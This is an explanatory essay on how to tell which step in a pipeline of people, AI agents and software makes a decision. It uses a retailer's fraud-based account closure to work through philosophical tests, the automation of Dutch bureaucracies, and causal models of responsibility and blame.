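# Locating the Decision in Pipelines of People and Software

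## What is a layered pipeline, and why is it hard to say where it decides?

Organizations increasingly use pipelines, chains of human and software steps that end in an action affecting people or assets. Banks use them to freeze accounts, brokers to buy shares, and platforms to remove posts. By the time the action happens, some people have written rules, others have approved the software for use, a model has picked out the case, and a clerk may have clicked a button. It is often unclear which of these steps was the decision. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have each proposed ways to tell, and their answers do not always match.

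A simple example is a retailer that closes accounts for suspected fraud. A statistical model gives each account a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the head of policy rules that the company may close any account scoring above 0.9. A risk committee approves an AI agent to apply the rule. The agent reads one customer's file, finds a score of 0.93, and proposes closing the account. A clerk approves the proposal, and the account system carries it out. The customer writes to ask who decided to close the account.

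Everyone involved has a true reason to say that someone else made the decision. The head of policy has never heard of the customer. The committee approved a system without seeing any particular file, and the clerk accepted a proposal that the rule allowed. The agent could not close any accounts. The account system closes any account named in an approved request.

The steps fall into five kinds, or layers.

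| Layer | What happens | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-setting | People fix in advance the rules, thresholds and permissions for handling cases | The head of policy sets the line at 0.9 |
| Deployment approval | Someone signs off on letting a system act on real cases | The risk committee approves the agent |
| Runtime choice | The software selects something in a particular case while it is running | The agent proposes closing this account |
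| Human approval | A person accepts or rejects one proposed action before it takes effect | The clerk approves |
| Execution | A further step carries the action out | The account system closes the account |

The top two layers operate once for thousands of customers, and the other three operate once for each customer. Real pipelines can lack a layer or pass through one several times. The wording of the rule also affects how much is left to decide. The head of policy wrote that the company *may* close accounts above 0.9, which leaves the agent some discretion, meaning a range of outcomes that the earlier layers have left open. The agent can propose closure, a temporary freeze, or nothing. If the rule had used "must" instead, a few lines of software could have compared two numbers, leaving almost nothing to choose.

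### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to "predict the next word" (*What is AI?*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization). By itself the model produces only text, such as answers, summaries or computer code, which it builds by predicting one word after another.

An AI agent here means a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines the term more broadly, to include any system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach its goals.

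A tool call is a model's request that other software do something. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one accepts. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input values. The developer's program, not the model, then runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model either requests another tool or stops. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead.

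The retailer's agent might call one tool to fetch the order history, another to look up disputed payments, and a third to put a closure proposal in the clerk's queue. The effect of that last request depends on how the retailer's engineers have connected it. The model could emit exactly the same text if they routed the request straight to the account system instead.

Approval steps like the clerk's are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customer traffic. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see any review that customers had added downstream. Having a human in the loop "in some way" can also mean much less than a clerk reading every file.

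Even a clerk who reads what arrives may see little of what led to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, uses the term "AI chain" for a run of automated steps in which the worker verifies only the last output.

At the retailer, that would leave the clerk with a proposal and perhaps a short summary. Information about which orders the agent opened and which it passed over would be at an earlier stage of the pipeline.

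### Prediction, recommendation, decision, execution

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A prediction estimates something unknown, such as whether an account is fraudulent. A recommendation proposes an action. A decision, in the everyday sense, adopts an action, and execution carries it out.

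Prediction, recommendation and decision are distinct concepts, but a single output can arguably be all three. Suppose the agent's message reads "Close this account: probable fraud, score 0.93." It is a prediction because it rates the account as probably fraudulent, and a recommendation because it names an action for the clerk to consider. It could also fairly be called a decision, because the rule left several outcomes open and the message picks one, which will take effect unless somebody objects.

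What separates a prediction from a decision is easiest to see in a bank loan, the example that Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, work through. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, a the bank's profit if that happens, b its loss if the applicant defaults, and c what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending is the better choice when

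pa − (1 − p)b > c, or equivalently p > (b + c)/(a + b).

The model outputs p. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the bank's business, so a change in interest rates can turn an acceptance into a refusal even if the prediction doesn't change.

The same arithmetic shows what the retailer's head of policy contributed. Suppose the fraud score is a true probability, closing a fraudulent account saves the company an amount L, and closing an honest one costs it C. Closing an account then saves money on average when the score exceeds C/(C + L). This threshold is 0.9 when C is nine times L. The head of policy may never have thought of it that way, but a threshold of 0.9 treats closing an honest account as nine times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one open. The fraud model's accuracy cannot show whether nine is the right number. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) makes the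 related point that a model that scores sales prospects has no variable for what the salesperson does, so its output alone cannot be advice about what to do.

Whether a system's output is a recommendation or a decision often depends on something outside the software. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, give the example of a system that suggests which candidate to hire. The suggestion is a recommendation while people evaluate it, but becomes a decision if the employer's system applies it automatically. On this wording, nobody can classify the agent's message just by reading it, because the classification depends on what happens next. That can depend on a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, but users can switch the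 approvals off. Anthropic found that newer users switched them off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

The same software can play very different roles depending on how it is integrated. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated it, and modeled three ways to integrate it. In the lightest, the tool handles applications and checks mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the second, the tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager previously prepared independently for a selection meeting. In the third, there is no meeting, and a cutoff on the ranking excludes everyone below it without any human assessor seeing them.

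All three designs use the same tool, so a rejected candidate could not learn from a description of the tool alone whether it had sorted their application or rejected it. The designs existed only on paper, so the study has no data on how recruiters behaved. Even in the least automated version, software rejects people who fail a mandatory requirement.

The second design is the awkward one because people remain in the process but work from the software's ranking. The retailer's clerk is in a similar position. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a case in its SCHUFA ruling, where it treated a credit score as itself a decision when the lender relied on it heavily.

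A decision is also distinct from its execution. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent whose model produces the text "process the refund". That text is information, which becomes a decision when the agent's planning component adopts it as the next step, and an action when a tool call goes out with credentials that can move money. By that usage, the retailer's agent has decided at least to *propose* closure before the clerk has seen anything, whereas under the Commission's wording the proposal is a recommendation for as long as a person evaluates it. Anthropic's developer guide uses "decision" more loosely than either, for something an engineer might extract from a model's text.

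### What turns on the answer

When a shopkeeper looks through the ledger and bars a customer, the shopkeeper is the person to ask for reasons, the person whose judgment to examine and habit to correct, and the person to blame. People want to locate a decision for these four purposes, which in a pipeline can lead to different steps.

A customer who asks "why?" is asking several questions. Only the head of policy can explain why the threshold is 0.9. Another question is why the agent proposed closing this account instead of freezing it. That concerns the runtime choice, and the clerk may know only what is in the on-screen summary. Brännström and colleagues argue that "Why was the candidate rejected?" concerns a whole process, of which the algorithm is one part. They also found that the recruitment tool sends some candidates' answers to human evaluators and scores the rest automatically, but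 the recruiter sees both kinds of score in the same form and cannot tell them apart. A recruiter could therefore explain a score sincerely and be wrong about where it came from.

Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction affects nobody until someone uses it, and a system that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another. An auditor who tested only the retailer's fraud model would therefore miss the choice of 0.9 as the threshold and whatever the agent does when a score exceeds it. The auditor also can't assume that people used an output just because it was available. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026), on prediction models in medicine, separates whether a recommendation entered the clinician's decision, how the clinician responded, and whether the treatment took place. Researchers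 can sometimes reconstruct afterwards what the model would have predicted for a patient, but they can't tell from this whether the clinician ever looked at the prediction.

The step that needs repair can also differ from the step where a person approves the action. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent proposes freezing risky accounts. One person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The lender doesn't record customers' gender, but the agent infers it from their names. The researchers built this flaw into a synthetic log, in which the agent proposed adverse action about 6 percentage points more often for accounts it took to be women's than for those it took to be men's at the same level of risk. The reviewer approved the freezes, but the fault arose earlier, in the agent's grounds for proposing them, and the researchers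 would fix it there.

That seems right for this fault, though the best place to fix an error isn't always where it began. If the retailer's account system waited thirty days before making a closure permanent, customers could catch mistakes from every earlier layer, but nobody would say that the account system had been deciding which accounts to close.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the lender is responsible for the frozen accounts, and that a human reviewer's approval does not shift this responsibility to the reviewer. They note that no court has yet divided responsibility between a firm that deploys an agent and the person who reviews its proposals. On this view, the retailer's customer would have a company to complain to, but the company still would not know whether the head of policy, the committee or the clerk had done anything wrong. Political theorists call this difficulty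 the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it.

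## What would make one step count as the decision?

To learn whether the head of policy, the committee or the clerk did anything wrong, the retailer would need to know what each had decided. Scholars have proposed at least five marks of a decision: the authority to settle a matter, the end of uncertainty about what to do, a real choice between alternatives, the last chance to stop the action, and responsiveness to reasons. When a shopkeeper bars a customer, that single decision has all five marks, but in a pipeline they can belong to different steps. Most of these ideas come from work on individual minds, legal rules and weapons, so they have to be adapted to fit a retailer.

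### Authority

On the authority test, the decision belongs to whoever is entitled to settle the matter, since some acts exist only because a rule gives someone the power to perform them. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) distinguished rules that command people from rules that give them powers, such as the power to make a will or a contract. A power-conferring rule amounts to "if you wish to do this, here is the way to do it". Likewise, legislators make law only if they follow the accepted procedure. An intern who borrowed the clerk's password could get an account shut, but the retailer could fairly reply that it had never decided to shut it.

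The hardest case for this test is an official who has the authority to decide but does none of the thinking. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch officials who awarded student grants. By the early 1980s, these officials pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, though they were still formally responsible for assessing applications.

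### Settling

The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, defines deciding to do something as a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may take weeks, and a person can want two incompatible things at once, such as lunch with friends and a class, both at noon. Deciding is the moment of settling on one. Mele also believes that uncertainty about what to do is part of what prompts every decision, so nobody decides without it. In his example, Al unlocks his office door every morning out of habit, intending to unlock it but not deciding to. If he heard a fight inside, he might stop, wonder whether to walk away, and then decide.

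In a pipeline, the settling test would pick out the step at which the customer's fate stopped being an open question, but there may be no such step. A clerk who has approved two hundred proposals and feels no doubt about the next one doesn't decide to approve it, just as Al doesn't decide to open his door. Unless the software can form intentions in Mele's sense, this particular account has been closed without anyone deciding to close it. Mele could reply that people do many things intentionally without deciding to do them, which is a reasonable account of how Al opens his door but won't satisfy the customer.

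Some philosophers doubt that the moment of deciding matters as much as Mele claims. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) explains that before deciding, people usually intend only to decide *what to do*, and this intention is too general to guide them towards one option. Wayne Wu, whom Shepherd quotes, calls judging and deciding "just the automatic culmination of an extended action". Shepherd disagrees, arguing that skilled deliberation and attention give people control at the moment itself. If Wu is right, an investigator at the retailer should spend less time on the clerk's click and more on the agent's earlier choices about which records to open.

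A critic reviewing Mele's *Aspects of Agency* adds a requirement from the philosopher Helen Steward, that settling a matter includes making the difference to which option occurs. A clerk who approved a closure but would have approved a freeze just as readily did not make that difference.

### Discretion

Under the discretion test, the decision is the step where real alternatives remain. A step that can produce only one result adds nothing to what earlier steps have fixed. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose work Bovens and Zouridis build on, argued that welfare workers and other front-line officials are in effect policy makers, because their daily choices become the policy that citizens experience.

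A coin toss shows that a step can have more than one possible outcome without being the decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Both outcomes were possible, but the decision was the person's choice to use a coin. Similarly, a model that chose at random between closing and freezing accounts would have as wide a range of outcomes as one that read every file carefully, but most people would want an explanation from whoever approved the random model.

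### The last opportunity to stop

An action that someone can still call off is not yet final, which is a reason to treat the last person able to call it off as the one who decides. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet thought that free will works in roughly this way. In his experiments, electrical activity in the brain began to build about 550 milliseconds before people flexed a wrist, but they reported becoming aware of an urge or intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet corrected the 200 milliseconds to 150 and held that the movement could no longer be stopped in the last 50, which left about 100 milliseconds to veto a movement that the brain had already begun to prepare.

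Mele rejects Libet's view that the early brain activity is a decision the person has yet to notice. It may instead be a cause of a later decision. Libet's equipment also saved a recording only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same activity occurred without a movement. Similarly, a high fraud score may usually lead to closure without being a decision to close.

In debates about autonomous weapons, Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone close to the action in space and time, but they doubt existing procedures are enough. They also cite the case of an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on.

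A harder case is the engineer on the retailer's night shift who could cut the power to the account system. This engineer had the last opportunity to stop every closure that night, but nobody would say the engineer decided any of them. To exclude the engineer, the test has to require that the person knew about the case or had the job of judging it, and those requirements come from the other tests.

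### Responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to explain "meaningful human control". In the weapons debate, the phrase refers to the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Their account starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

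The *tracking* condition requires the system's behavior to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. One image classifier was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The retailer's fraud model might be right about most accounts in the same way, for instance by flagging people who have recently moved house.

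The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

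In their most difficult case, nobody meets the tracing condition. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the retailer. Its engineers might know that the agent misreads joint accounts and trust the clerk to catch the mistakes, while the clerk expects to be blamed for mistakes but believes the agent doesn't make them. The account would still close, although no one person both understood the agent's limits and expected to answer for its mistakes.

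The tracking condition has a different drawback for locating a decision. The relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators, policy-makers or operators, so a system can meet the condition even if no single step stands out as the decision. The theory is meant to determine when a system is under control, so this is not a flaw in it.

### The tests applied to the account closure

The table assumes that the retailer has given the clerk the power to approve closures and that the account system acts at once.

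| Test | Deciding step for this customer | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Human approval | A company rule that only a manager may close accounts |
| Settling | Human approval if the clerk was in doubt; otherwise the agent's runtime choice, or no step at all on Mele's strict definition | The clerk's working habits |
| Discretion | Runtime choice, since the agent could propose closure, a freeze or nothing | "Must" instead of "may" in the rule |
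| Last opportunity to stop | Human approval | A waiting period before closure |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Tracking: runtime choice, if the agent would have responded to an innocent explanation. Tracing: deployment approval, if the committee understood the agent | A clerk who reads the whole file and knows the agent's weaknesses |

Much of the disagreement depends on how the clerk works. A clerk who opened the file, hesitated and then approved would pass the settling, authority and last-opportunity tests, and could fairly be called the person who decided. A clerk who clicks by habit would still pass the authority and last-opportunity tests, but few, if any, of the others. The system's log could be identical in both cases. None of the five tests addresses the causal question of whether the account would have stayed open without a given step.

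The head of policy does not appear in the table, even though the line at 0.9 exposed this customer to closure, because each test covered only one account. If the customer had asked who decided that accounts *like* this one may be closed, the head of policy would easily pass the authority, settling and discretion tests. So it matters whether applying the rule to another account is a new decision or only carries out an old one.

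### Is applying a rule a fresh decision?

Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives a reason to think that the last step before an action often isn't the decision. People make plans because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others. Plans would serve neither purpose if people constantly reconsidered them, so people leave them alone by default. Someone who plans to take a cab at six, and sees that it is six, normally tries to take one without deciding again.

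New information does not always change this. Suppose someone has chosen the theater over a piano concert, and on the way learns that a string quartet is also playing. This could prompt them to reconsider, but reconsidering takes time and effort and may upset other plans. Bratman concludes that going to the theater can be reasonable even if the person, on reflection, would reasonably have chosen the quartet. He argues against Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to "an interim report" that has no special hold on a person whose view of the situation turns out to be wrong. If Davidson were right, each application of a rule would look much more like a new decision.

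Plans in Bratman's sense are also partial. His own plan to fly home on Sunday did not specify how he would get to the airport. A limousine in the afternoon would have clashed with meeting a friend, so he still had to choose between a cab and a bus. The retailer's rule is also partial. It settled whether 0.93 is high enough for closure, so neither the agent nor the clerk decided that. It did not settle whether to close the account or freeze it, and the agent's proposal was new on that point.

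A "must" rule would leave nothing to fill in. In a later discussion of reaction-time experiments, Mele considers the idea that people form a conditional intention, "if x happens, do y", and that detecting x then produces the action without any further intention. A rule to close every account that scores above 0.9 would work like that, with the head of policy supplying the intention and the software detecting the scores.

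One weakness in the comparison is that Bratman's planner is also the person who acts, and so can notice the poster for the string quartet. At the retailer, the head of policy made the plan, but the clerk sees the unexpected cases. The clerk may not be able to reopen the rule, and the head of policy, who can, will never see the file.

Hart's argument supports the opposite view. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, a feature he later called the open texture of rules. In the penumbra, he argued, logic cannot supply the answer, and "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Suppose the retailer's agent finds a joint account on which only one holder looks fraudulent.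 Whether "account" in the rule covers the innocent holder's half falls in the penumbra, and whoever answers that question is making a decision, even if the answer looks like routine processing.

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that how a rule applies can be unclear even in its core. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller asked about patriots who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule can never determine an outcome by themselves. The retailer's equivalent might be a dummy account that scores 0.99 but would be pointless to close, because the security team uses it to test the fraud model.

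Fuller's example shows that every application of a rule depends on nothing strange going on, but it doesn't follow that someone decides this each time. People usually rely on habits of noticing, as Bratman says, and a question can stay closed without anybody considering it. So applying a rule to a plain case is not a new decision, provided that someone would have noticed if the case had not been plain. Al would have noticed, because he would have heard the fight, but a few lines of software that compare a score with 0.9 would close the security team's account along with the rest.

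### From front-line officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis traced how rules and software took over from officials' judgment in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants originally had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

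Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, which left officials less freedom. After a new law in 1986, most of the staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. By the 1990s, applicants were starting to enter the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

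Traffic fines changed in the same way. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could once let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, under a new legal regime, cameras and computers handled most cases, and a missing sign was no longer a reason to reduce the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned statutes into software and had to choose how to define vague terms. The designers of the student-grant system built one reading of the travel-expenses rules into its algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

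This account is persuasive, but the word "moved" obscures a change in the kind of choice. Bovens and Zouridis themselves note that the designers' discretion concerns making general rules, not applying them to individuals. The department head who saw the car made a choice about one student, while the designer of the travel-expenses algorithm made a choice about all students without considering any of them individually. On the discretion test, the designer is the better candidate for having decided, but nobody now does the old official's job of looking at one person and choosing.

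*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Software also selected many of the cases that people saw, for example by flagging possible fraud. Even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Formal authority stayed where it was, because a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new software application or data link. The authority and discretion tests therefore lead to different answers about the same agencies.

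Other researchers dispute how much discretion front-line staff have lost. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that automation had concealed the discretion of operational staff rather than shifted it. They also cite a study in which inspectors behaved strategically to protect their room for judgment. The thesis also covers only large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. An if-then rule is much easier to turn into software than a law that requires an official to weigh several interests.

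### One decision, many decisions, or a matter of purpose

The traditional view is that one step is the decision and everything else is preparation or follow-through. This fits Mele's picture of deciding as a momentary act and describes the old grants office fairly well. The official who knew the student, weighed the circumstances and set the amount came close to passing all five tests, although a superior had to sign.

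Critics can object that when the tests pick out different steps, calling one step "the" decision just means preferring one test. A defender could combine the tests and reply that the decision is the latest step at which someone with authority seriously considered an alternative. This rule is sensible and works if the clerk hesitated. If the clerk did not, the rule places the decision with the head of policy, who considered alternatives to 0.9 but never considered this customer.

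A second view holds that the decision is spread across the whole pipeline. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, much as some philosophers treat a notebook as part of its owner's memory. A more mundane argument comes from the Dutch agencies. The tax authority's computer uses employers' data to set a citizen's official income, and other agencies' computers use that figure to calculate benefits. If a family loses its allowance, it would be arbitrary to pick one of these computers as the place where the decision was made.

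One worry about treating the decision as spread across the whole pipeline is that nobody would have to explain it. Defenders of this view can reply that the shares need not be equal or vague. The head of policy settled how high a score is too high, the committee settled whether the agent was fit to use, the agent chose closure over a freeze, and the clerk let the closure through. Each person can answer for their own share, and someone must also answer for the agent's. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the pipeline now contains several decisions, each made at a particular step.

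On the third view, which step counts as the decision depends on why someone is asking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly call control "context- and norm-dependent", because people must first settle whose reasons matter and how responsive a system needs to be. A self-driving car, for example, has to follow traffic law but can ignore the law of war. A customer who asks "why not a freeze?" needs the step with discretion, a lawyer who asks whether the closure was valid needs the step with authority, and an engineer trying to prevent the next mistake needs the step that failed to track a relevant fact.

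The person asking sets the purpose, not the retailer, which might otherwise choose one that makes the clerk's step count as the decision. Once the purpose is fixed, the answer depends on facts that the retailer can't change afterwards, such as whether the clerk could see the order history.

The purpose-relative view seems the best of the three, mainly because it explains why the other two are attractive. When one person passes every test, as the shopkeeper does, every purpose leads to the same step, and we can safely speak of *the* decision. The view works less well for blame, because people disagree about what blame requires. A manager might blame the clerk for having the last chance to stop the closure, while the clerk blames the committee for approving an agent it didn't understand. They could agree on every fact and on the purpose of the inquiry and still disagree about which test to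 use.

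## Can a causal model pick out the deciding step?

The manager who blames the clerk and the clerk who blames the committee are both making causal claims. Each believes the account would still be open if whoever they blame had acted differently. Causal models make such claims precise enough to check, and researchers have used them to build formulas that score each step's contribution or label some steps as decisions. These formulas are useful, but someone must first decide what goes into the model, and at the retailer that choice settles much of the dispute.

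### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how their values depend on one another. Halpern (2014) introduces the idea in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, F = min(L, M). The equals sign assigns a value to F, as it would in a computer program, so a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

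To find out what would have happened without the match, a modeler deletes whatever normally determines M, sets M to 0, and recalculates the other values. This is called an intervention.

A simple model of the account closure has three equations:

P = R × D × U

H = P × V

X = H × S

R is 1 if the rule permits closure at a score of 0.93, and D is 1 if the committee has approved the agent. P is 1 if the agent proposes closure, H if the clerk approves it, S if the account system is working, and X if the account closes. U stands for whatever inclines the agent to propose closure, and V for whatever inclines the clerk to accept. These two are *exogenous*, meaning the modeler takes their values as given from outside the model. The others are *endogenous*, and the modeler can ask what caused them and what they caused. For this customer, every variable equals 1.

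### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a step is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use the test widely in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Running the test in the model means setting one variable to 0 and checking whether X also becomes 0.

If the head of policy had set the threshold at 0.95, R would be 0. The agent would have proposed nothing, the clerk would have had nothing to approve, and the account would have stayed open. It would also have stayed open if the committee had rejected the agent, the agent had proposed a freeze, the clerk had refused, or the account system had failed. All five layers are therefore but-for causes. The but-for test can rule out a bystander, such as a compliance officer who received a copy of the proposal and had no power over it, but it can't single out one step when every step was necessary.

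The but-for test also picks out too many causes. The account would not have closed if the customer had never opened it, or if the engineer on the night shift had cut the power. Lawyers distinguish causes from conditions, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. Halpern suggests that modelers can treat conditions as exogenous variables, which cannot be causes in his framework. A modeler who treats the 0.9 rule as background has therefore ruled out the head of policy as a cause before running any test.

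Another way to exclude conditions is to ignore comparisons with situations less normal than the one that actually occurred. Cutting the power would be abnormal, so the engineer no longer counts as a cause. But rejecting a proposal would also be unusual for a clerk who has approved every one for a year. If "normal" means usual, this clerk doesn't count as a cause either, and clerks could stop being causes by approving everything. If "normal" means doing what the job requires, the clerk still counts, even though the model's equations are the same under both meanings.

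People who judge such chains treat some necessary links as more responsible than others. Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people assign causal responsibility when a chain that includes an AI system ends in harm, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants held the AI more responsible when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, but they held the human more responsible when the human set both, even though the human was further from the outcome. They also rated the AI's distant developer as highly causal.

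These participants seem to have applied something like the discretion test. If so, they would rate the retailer's agent as more causal under a "may" rule than under a "must" rule. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants rated the human as more causal for the same action, which discretion alone would not explain.

### Backups and spare approvals

The but-for test can also pick out too few steps. Suppose the retailer runs a nightly script that closes any account above 0.9 that is still open at midnight. The clerk approves the closure at noon. Without this approval, the account would still have closed at midnight, so the approval is not a but-for cause. Yet the account closed because the clerk approved it, and the script played no part.

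Philosophers call this preemption. Halpern and Judea Pearl designed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event, to deal with it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version, which has three conditions:

1. The step and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would have been different without the step, if some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had.
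3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may be a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not.

In the example, the modeler holds fixed that the script closed nothing. The account would then stay open without the clerk's approval, so the approval is a cause. The script's presence is not a cause, because the account would still have closed at noon without the script.

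Redundant approvals cause a different problem. Suppose two of the retailer's clerks review each proposal, and closure goes ahead unless both object. If both approve, neither approval is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough.

The original Halpern-Pearl definition lets the modeler imagine that the second clerk had objected. The first clerk's approval would then have made the difference, so each approval is a cause. Halpern's modified definition doesn't allow the modeler to change the second clerk's vote in this way. It counts the two approvals together as the cause, and each as part of it.

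### Degrees of responsibility

Both versions give yes-or-no answers, but people often want to know how much a step mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a step's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that step. A step that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

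With two clerks, the closure equation becomes

X = P × max(H₁, H₂) × S.

The first clerk's approval would become decisive if the second clerk objected. That is one change, so k = 1 and each clerk scores 1/2. The rule, the deployment approval, the agent's proposal and the account system are each decisive without any other change, so each scores 1.

The score measures how replaceable a step was, so the agent's score being twice a clerk's does not mean the agent was twice as important. If closure required both approvals, each clerk would score 1. If there were ten clerks who all approved, and closure went ahead unless all ten objected, each would score 1/10 for clicking the same button. The scores are also not shares of a whole, since the six in the two-clerk example add up to 5. Du and Chen (2026) make the same point about the grades in *Audita*, a proposed system for auditing groups of AI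 agents and machines.

An organization could exploit this by adding reviewers whose approval is never needed. *HANSARD* (2026), another design for investigating harm by AI agents, treats spreading an act across redundant agents as a form of laundering. It includes a measure that rises as each agent's separate effect approaches zero.

These two designs differ in the formula they use. *Audita* uses Halpern's modified definition and divides 1 by the number of steps in the joint cause plus the number of variables held fixed, which still gives the two clerks 1/2 each. *HANSARD* rejects 1/(k + 1) for the modified definition because k counts variables moved away from their actual values, and the modified definition moves none.

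This changes the score of the clerk who preempted the nightly script. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the clerk 1, because the script's inactivity is already a fact and needs no change. Du and Chen's formula gives 1/2, because it counts that inactivity as a variable held fixed. Chockler and Halpern's formula would also give 1/2 if the model excluded the strange scenario in which the script is working, the account is open at midnight, and nothing happens.

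The equations so far are deterministic, but a language model may give different answers to the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore describes rerunning an agent many times from one step to measure how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers systems that involve chance, including those whose agents weigh the responsibility they may incur against their rewards.

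### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets.

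Suppose the first of the retailer's two clerks is 90% sure that the second will approve. The first clerk's degree of blame for approving is then 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. A clerk who never thought about the second clerk might have no such belief. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers may care more about what a person should have known, such as a drug's documented side effects, than about what the person knew.

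Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. Du and Chen give a good reason not to treat a causal score as a finding of fault. They imagine a malicious insider who issues a harmful command whenever an innocent colleague's message arrives, and otherwise behaves well. The innocent message is a but-for cause and gets the maximum score. *Audita* therefore finds someone culpable only if that person also breached a duty. The retailer's clerk may likewise score 1 without having done anything wrong.

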